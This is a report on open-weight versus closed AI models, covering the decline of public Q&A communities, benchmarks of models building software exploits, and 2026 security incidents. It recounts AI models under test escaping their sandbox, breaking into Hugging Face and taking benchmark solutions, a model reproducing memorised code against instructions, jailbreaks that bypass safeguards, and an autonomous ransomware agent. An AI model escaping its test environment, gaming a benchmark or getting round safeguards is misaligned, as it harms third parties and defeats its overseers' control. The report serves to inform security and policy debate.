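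*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight fall in views of some scientific subjects in the second half of 2024 but does not settle the cause. PPC Land mentions an 8% drop in human traffic over a year, while total visits rose because automated programs were collecting more pages. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since people have to visit an article to notice and correct a mistake. But an encyclopedia can keep its editors longer than a help forum keeps its questioners, because people don't write articles to solve an urgent problem.

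### From public answers to private records

If a programmer asks on Stack Overflow how to get an old library to work with a new database, other people with the same problem can find the answer through a search engine. Someone may add a warning two years later that the fix no longer works. Any company or volunteer group can train a model on the exchange, because contributors publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit.

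If a programmer asks a closed model a question, only the programmer and the model's developer have a record of the conversation. Other people with the same question have to ask it again, and may get slightly different answers. Only the developer accumulates records of all these conversations.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this concentrates the AI industry. Competitors lose open data they could have trained on, while the leading developer gains private data that helps it improve its model and attract more users. In the earlier example of compute and knowledge, this would increase the leader's knowledge advantage without any change in computing power.

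The studies show that people wrote fewer public posts, but they don't measure how much private conversations with AI improve a model. Developers also cannot use every conversation, since many business contracts forbid training on customers' data. Rivals can use distillation to recover some of what a model has learned. A move to Discord takes answers out of reach of search engines without giving them to an AI company.

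The same researchers warned that a shortage of new human answers could hold back future models. That has not happened with programming so far, as models have become much better at it even though new questions on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared. Models can learn from documentation and published code, and developers can train them by running the code they write and checking whether it works. This is less reassuring for small AI developers, because Stack Overflow's answers were free to everyone, while private records and large-scale experiments favour companies with many users and processors.

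Some platforms now charge for access to the human conversation that remains public. OpenAI has signed agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit, and PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter. Large companies can afford such fees more easily than volunteer projects can.

People who run an open-weight model at home keep their questions from the large developers, but they add to public knowledge only if they publish what they find. KIberblick recommends asking about open-source software in the project's own public forum, where the answer can help other people and future models.

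### Volunteers' motives and the work of checking

People who answer questions for free often get something in return, such as a good reputation or evidence of skill to show an employer. AI may make both less valuable. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

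Ching's explanation is "signal compression". When anyone can produce a good answer with AI, readers can no longer tell who is an expert, so experts have less reason to take part. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* suggests that the same could happen in classrooms and workplaces.

A simpler explanation is that experts mostly write answers and had fewer questions to answer. Records of who posted cannot show why people stopped. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest an explanation between these two, that answering earns less recognition when fewer people visit the site. Stack Overflow seems to take this loss of recognition seriously. In September 2026 it brought back Developer Story, a profile where programmers can display their contributions.

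AI also creates work for the volunteers who check what others submit. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research in which Reddit moderators struggled to maintain quality with limited tools for detecting machine-written text. The review also notes that people trust each other less when they merely suspect that AI wrote a message.

In May 2023, Stack Overflow privately told its moderators to stop flagging machine-written content, and many of them went on strike. Wu and colleagues later studied 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 people. As the former contributor's essay recounts, they concluded that AI had triggered the strike but that the underlying cause was years of decisions made without consultation. The company could have avoided some of the damage by treating its volunteers differently.

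Open-source maintainers face the flood of poor submissions that Williams compares to a denial-of-service attack. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after receiving many worthless ones written by AI. Yet a few months earlier, researchers using AI tools had helped him find dozens of real bugs. AI's effect on a project therefore depends on how quickly its maintainers can tell good reports from bad ones.

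### AI as an aid to learning and contributing

The main reply to these concerns is that AI also makes it easier to learn and contribute. A beginner can ask a model a basic question without fear that someone will close it as a duplicate. More advanced contributors can use a model for ideas, as the Yale students did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Korean Wikipedia provides some of the best measurements of this effect. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) examines WikiVault, an AI writing tool that its editors have used, and compares articles edited with the tool to similar articles:

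| Measure | Week of the edit | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of existing articles, relative to similar ones | 9.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Views of existing articles, relative to similar ones | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

The estimate for views after four weeks is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.06 to 3.8 times. Newly created articles were also 68% longer than comparable ones in their first week and had 28% more views.

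Editors can evidently produce much more text with such a tool, and people read the articles. But length and views do not measure accuracy, and other editors still have to check the additions. Editors' output of articles on subjects missing from English Wikipedia stayed fairly stable, so the tool seems to have mainly helped bring existing knowledge into Korean. This is valuable to Korean readers, but it adds less to what the world's volunteers know collectively.

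The evidence on learning is weaker. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people programmed and wrote faster with AI, but people can finish a task sooner without understanding it better. Burtch and colleagues point out that beginners are the least able to recognise a model's mistakes. A beginner alone with a chatbot may believe a wrong answer that other people could have corrected on a public forum.

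Making contributions easier does not necessarily weaken the largest developers, either. Stack Overflow's respondents used two coding agents most: Anthropic's Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%), which is owned by Microsoft through its subsidiary GitHub. When volunteers write free software with these tools, they add the finished code to the commons, but their failed attempts and corrections, which could be valuable training data, usually stay private.

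## Controlled tests of open-weight models in cyberattack and defence

In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that builds exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April because of this ability. But an exploit is only one part of an attack, and software owners can use the same model to find and repair flaws first.

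### From a flaw to a successful attack

Most attacks on software start with a flaw that someone has found. A proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw and often crashes the program, proves that the flaw exists but not that anyone can do harm with it. An exploit uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access. It is harder to build because modern software has several layers of defence, and getting through them may take more than one flaw. The attacker then has to choose targets, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and often move from the first machine to others on the same network.

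According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, exploit-building has been the step most held back by a shortage of expertise. But Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. On this view, an agent that helps privately with many ordinary tasks could have a larger effect than an agent that writes excellent exploits, and tests of exploit-building would miss much of the danger.

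Each of the main tests covers only some of these steps. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether models can develop exploits for known flaws. CyScenarioBench, from the AI security company Irregular, simulates attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment combined finding flaws with exploiting them.

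| Test | Part of the attack | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a flaw | Software with a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitBench | Building an exploit | 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine, with their fixes | Up to 16 abilities, ending in full control of the engine |
| ExploitGym | Building an exploit | 898 known flaws, each with a proof of concept | Running forbidden code and retrieving a secret |
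| Epoch AI's Firefox study | Finding flaws and building an exploit | Firefox's public code, including recent fixes | A web page that takes a file from a test computer |
| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out an attack in stages | A simulated network | Reaching the attack's objective |

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model's score is not the share of flaws it can exploit. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, although the model never gained full control.

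ExploitGym's main trials give models two hours per flaw, with some of the software's defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded by exploiting the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Mythos Preview also retrieved the secret by some other route in another 69 tasks. Anthropic ran these trials itself. It also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked those results and transcripts.

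### How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, which is not meaningfully lower. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

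| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Z.ai stood to gain from a high score, and a model trained on one kind of task may be weaker at others. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

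Testers with no model to sell support the claim of a large improvement. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI, though part of a government competing with China over AI, had already concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

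Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison with a closed model, Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). A difference of six could easily be chance, so the two models performed about equally well on this test.

A success rate of 12% is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because a program can keep trying. If every attempt on a flaw had an independent 12% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

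1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

In practice, successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so repeated attempts would help less with the hard ones.

Anthropic sells closed models and had already chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, so it benefits if people regard open-weight rivals as dangerous. But its study also showed that a competitor had almost caught up with a model it had presented as exceptional, which was bad publicity for Anthropic. In May, Cheng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out about three months later. Anthropic's best models had improved in the meantime, however, and in October Barry still put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

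GLM-5.3 did less well at complete attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A single success shows that a model can complete a scenario but not how reliably, which matters because a real attacker who sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt.

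Irregular also found a problem with tests that use public code. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had partly relied on code reconstructed from memory. Comparing a program with a remembered original can reveal a planted flaw, but not one that was always there. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular prohibited it. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so high scores on familiar software may exaggerate the abilities of both open and closed models.

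### Epoch AI's Firefox study

GLM-5.3's success against Firefox is less likely to be due to memorisation, because Epoch AI used versions of the browser released after the model. Epoch does not sell models and has less at stake in the result than Anthropic or Z.ai.

The study examined the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public code before it releases the version that contains them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but a reader who recognises what a change repairs learns of a flaw that still exists on users' computers.

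Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe a set-up meant to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

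The model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The computing cost was about $1,000 per version at hosting services' prices.

Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal would probably need some of this preparation, but not all of it. The $1,000 figure is a good guide to the cost of repeating an attack, but it understates the cost of the first one.

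Published fixes were not enough for attacks on the most recent versions, which also needed a flaw that nobody had published. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although Epoch spent about another $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the Firefox result does not apply to every well-maintained program.

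In Anthropic's earlier study of published fixes, Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six is not a better result, because Anthropic counted successes per fix, while Epoch let GLM-5.3 choose among the available fixes and required only one way into each version. Together, the studies suggest that many individual fixes are hard to exploit, but that a browser may receive enough fixes at once for an attacker to choose among them.

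### The effect of safeguards

GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but they did little in these tests. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and none of the services that Epoch used stopped the work on Firefox. Epoch had presented that task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do.

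Fasano and colleagues report that the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Other closed models are less resistant. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

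Better refusals would not stop people who run the model themselves, so weak safeguards on hosted versions matter mainly because they let attackers avoid paying for suitable hardware.

### Open-weight models in defence

Open-weight models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. In June, GLM-5.2 was tested by Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, and Graphistry, which sells software for investigating security data. The model matched leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and at investigating security incidents, which involves searching logs for traces of an attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports both results and says GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. SecureWorld's *Alert* says it was in roughly the same range as Mythos on Semgrep's narrow detection tasks.

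Both companies could profit from a cheap model that works well with products like theirs, but their findings are compatible with CAISI's. GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn flaws into exploits. Defenders often don't need this skill, because a software owner can repair a flaw without building an exploit for it. Defenders thus had an open-weight model that was strong at detection about two months before GLM-5.3 brought similar skill in building exploits.

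Lebovic tests models on ten unpublished flaws that his team discovered, which avoids the problem of memorised answers. The models must find and exploit each flaw, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. In *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, Lebovic reports that the open-weight GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it. Ten flaws are too few for a general ranking, but the result is evidence that open-weight models' skill at finding flaws does not come only from familiarity with public tests.

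The software around a model also affects the results. The security researcher Iozzo found that improving it closes much of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Cheng and colleagues note that, apart from Mythos Preview, only one entry on the ExploitBench leaderboard, also a closed model, had gained full control of Chrome's code engine at that time. It did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with its developer's private tools. Volunteers can contribute a great deal to such software, because testing and improving it takes far less computing power than training a model.

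The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, produced free systems that search programs for flaws and write repairs without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, the seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists had to publish their systems as open source, so maintainers can now adapt them. However, the teams had relied heavily on closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so users of a free system could still have to pay a large developer. Open-weight models as good as GLM-5.3 make it more practical to run such systems without paying for a closed model.

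Companies have also released open-weight tools for defence. Cisco published Antares, a set of models that search code for vulnerabilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3. Z.ai and its partners, which included Chinese universities and security companies, reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. They rated 1,097 of these, or 45%, as medium to high severity. Some flaws were about 40 years old, which suggests that many human reviewers had missed them.

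### The cost of sorting results

Finding possible flaws improves security only after someone has checked and repaired them. The CyberGym team also used AI agents to look for new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the agents produced 759 crashes, which manual sorting reduced to 9 confirmed new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

Assuming each crash takes half an hour to examine, the sorting alone would take about 380 hours, or 42 hours for each confirmed flaw. Tools that group duplicates would shorten the work. But many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, and a large company can spare a week of an engineer's time much more easily than they can.

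Attackers have less sorting to do because they can stop at the first flaw that serves their purpose, while a defender who stops there may leave others open. Defenders also have to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and deliver it. Systems that write and test their own repairs, like those from DARPA's contest, could therefore help defenders more than better flaw-finding would.

### Whether equal access favours defenders

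Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos Preview. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Anthropic had given selected defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, in which they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became public. Restricted access protects the programs those defenders choose to examine, but it does less for small projects they don't choose.

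For flaws that nobody knows about yet, equal access favours whoever searches first. In Epoch's study, GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt on the recent versions, so a defender running the same model would probably have found it too. The search would have cost little compared with the damage from a successful attack. Owners who scan their code before release can remove many of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find.

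This advantage depends on owners doing the search. Owners who develop new code privately control its release date and can examine it before anyone else sees it. Open-source projects usually work in public, so an attacker can examine a change on the day it appears. Old code that nobody maintains has no defender to search it first.

Once a fix is public, the outcome depends mainly on speed. If an exploit takes E days to build and the fix takes G days to reach a user, that user is exposed for G − E days, or not at all if the fix arrives first. In the table below, two days is the limit Epoch set in its Firefox study, and 21 days is an illustrative figure for a human specialist.

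| Time for a fix to reach users | Exposure if an exploit takes 21 days | Exposure if an exploit takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | None | None |
| 7 days | None | 5 days |
| 28 days | 7 days | 26 days |
| 90 days | 69 days | 88 days |

Faster exploit-building makes the greatest proportional difference to software whose updates used to arrive just in time. A weekly update would have been fast enough against the specialist, but it leaves users exposed for five days to attackers using the model. Products that take three months to update were already exposed for most of that period. For them, the main change is that more people can exploit the delay, since attackers no longer need a specialist.

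Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. Attackers may already be watching for fixes. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix drew a scan within ten minutes. Even after a release, companies often test browser updates before installing them on employees' computers, which adds further delay.

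Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shortening the time from testing to release, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. The first recommendation is awkward for open-source projects because outsiders cannot review a fix they cannot see. The projects therefore lose some of the scrutiny that Raymond considered open source's main advantage.

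Keeping source code secret does not guarantee that software is safe. Mythos Preview studied 21 fixes to the core of Windows, which is closed-source, and built complete exploits for the flaws behind 8 of them without seeing the source code. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

More defensive searching can also help attackers. When volunteers find a flaw and a fix is published, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix and exploit it against anyone who has not installed the update. If a project repairs 50 flaws in a month but its users update twice a year, its latest version becomes safer while the copies in use become easier to attack. The same discoveries are much more valuable when updates install automatically within days.

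Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls the claim overstated. Copying a defensive program costs almost nothing, as Delangue suggests, but every organisation still has to install it and act on its warnings.

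Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, and the tests are too narrow to settle it. Equal access to AI models probably helps a browser with a paid security team and automatic updates. It is more likely to harm users of router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. SecureWorld raises the same concern about industrial equipment and other connected devices. Their owners may have the same model as an attacker but still have to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix.

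## Incidents that tested open and closed models in practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Closed models would not help the defenders investigate, so they used an open-weight one. The following month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills that attackers could use as freely as defenders. People have argued since about how much harm this has done.

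### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how the intruder got in. Hugging Face runs programs that process the datasets people upload. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in these programs and run code on one of the company's machines. It then took control of that machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

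A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. To work out what tens of thousands of automated actions had done, the responders gave AI agents the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

The responders had first tried leading closed models through their developers' services. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and exploits, and the services' filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company.

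On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied their software packages and used it to reach a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym, and took some from its production database.

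OpenAI concluded that the models had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions. Anthropic has also lost control of tests. Its *Security* news page lists three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems.

### Whether the defenders needed an open-weight model

Supporters of open models saw the break-in as a vindication. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a closed model carried out the attack, and that an open model helped after other closed models failed to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes a similar point in a Fortune article, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026): "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models, but his account of the refusals is plausible, because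 a filter that blocks exploits will block them for investigators too.

The case is good evidence that a closed service can fail defenders during an emergency, and that running a model on their own hardware avoids the problem. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, but adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but good enough to read logs. It needs expensive hardware, which Hugging Face had. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader wondered whether smaller organisations could manage with a much smaller model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark machines could run GLM-5.2, but offered no test results.

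The break-in is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in particular, since wider access to closed models might also have worked. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards for security professionals. OpenAI had a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but added Hugging Face only after the attack. If the responders had had that access in early July, they might have been able to analyse the logs with a closed model.

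Trusted access has drawbacks too. An organisation has to obtain it before an attack, and most organisations do not expect to be attacked by anyone in particular. The logs and credentials would also have gone to an outside company, which in this case could have been OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack.

The incident is also an argument for closed models. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public services would have identified the activity as unsafe. Those guardrails run on OpenAI's systems, and nobody could impose them on people running an equally capable open-weight model.

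### Project Glasswing

To help defenders, Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in important software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

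Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, but repairs there were much slower:

| Stage of the open-source scan, May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
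| Of those, repaired | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports unchecked because maintainers asked for them. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched, partly because many reports were recent. Several maintainers also told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Companies using a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

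The most critical assessment is by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. Garrity also cites curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

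These figures understate what the project achieved. The ledger appears to cover only the open-source scan, so it leaves out partners' repairs to their own software, such as Mozilla's 271. Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger's fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count from Anthropic of 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, which still leaves about seven in eight flaws without a confirmed repair.

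Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. Garrity thinks this shows the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the project worked as intended and owners repaired flaws before attackers found them.

Glasswing's partners briefly had a stronger model than any open-weight user. In June, the security writer Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Glasswing began. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification programme in October into a scheme with three levels of access. The change lets more defenders use Anthropic's models, but maintainers still have to write and release the fixes.

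### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

People can also lose permission to use a closed model. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the administration acted after hearing of a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards.

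Z.ai took advantage of the timing by giving subscribers GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June, while the industry was still unsettled by what the AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, called an effective ban on Fable 5. The interruption was temporary, and Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that he could use Fable 5 again by 22 July, although it would not proofread his article about the break-in and transferred him to a less capable model.

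Customers had not caused the interruption and Anthropic had not chosen it, so customers' access depended on the American government as well as on their supplier. Switching to another closed model would be enough for most work. But the government was also pressuring OpenAI, so a second American supplier was less of a safeguard than it might seem.

Someone with downloaded weights could have kept working, but would have depended mainly on Chinese companies for the next strong open-weight model.

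### The surge in October 2026

GLM-5.3 had been public for about two months when a series of serious software flaws and break-ins came to light in the third week of October. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes the debate over what people called "Black October".

The best-known flaws were in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports two, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and says that details leaked before fixes were ready. Another flaw, in the code-hosting software GitLab, was rated 10, the maximum. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, dates that flaw to 2014. *Is this the new cyber normal?* by the developer Silcock (2026) also lists problems at the hosting company Railway, in musl (a basic library for Linux programs) and in LiteLLM (a tool for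 connecting software to language models).

Some of these incidents were disclosures of flaws that had not necessarily been exploited, and others were attacks. Someone tried to exploit the GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a free operating system. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the project rebuilt its server and discovered that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the faulty version of the Ruby programming language was still there. A project can respond quickly and still be exposed if a repair has several parts.

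The timing is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 caused the surge. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days after reporting a flaw to the software's owner before they publish it, so a flaw published on 21 October may have been reported on 23 July, before GLM-5.3 was public. Leaks and attacks do not follow this timetable, but a month with many disclosures may reflect the tools available about three months earlier. By then, researchers also had Mythos Preview and several stronger closed models.

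Other incidents had causes unrelated to open weights. Silcock's list includes Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat. eMudhra, an Indian company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity, had relied on trivially weak keys, one of which was the number 4. According to Le Fil IA, a researcher says Claude, a closed model, broke the keys in response to a single request.

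### Recorded criminal use

Criminals were interested in open-weight models before GLM-5.3. In June, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some told it they wanted to protect their company from an attack. Others got it to explain how to bypass its own limits. An analyst at another security company, Halcyon, said criminals who used to buy special hacking models or stolen access to closed ones could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools.

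The GuidePoint consultant also thought that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks were poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. Forum posts are good evidence of interest but not of damage. But the skill required may be falling. Lambert's podcast episode with Florian Brand, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), links to two companies that sell access to "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified to remove their refusals. Customers don't need their own hardware or the knowledge to modify a model.

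Reports of actual attacks usually identify the method or the group, but not the model. The security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent, which it called Jadepuffer, carried out a ransomware attack in July without human help. A second version targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace, on company networks. Forlini reports both cases without naming the model behind either.

Le Fil IA reports that Microsoft traced another campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The group used ARTEX, an open framework for AI agents that test computer security, to attack the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. The campaign is evidence that attackers benefit from openly shared software, but not evidence about open weights, because such a framework can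 often run on a closed model too.

Criminals also misuse closed models, and those cases are easier to document. In September, Anthropic reported on malicious operations it had found and disrupted on Claude over eight months. Z.ai could investigate customers of its hosted service in the same way, but not people who run GLM-5.3 themselves. Published cases may therefore make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are.

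### Why attacks are hard to trace to a model

An attack leaves commands, malicious files and network connections on the victim's machines. These can show that an AI agent was probably involved, but they may not identify the model, because different models can issue the same commands. The record of the model's prompts and answers is usually the best evidence of which one was used. The developer of a closed model may have that record, but if the attacker ran the model on their own machine, only the attacker has it.

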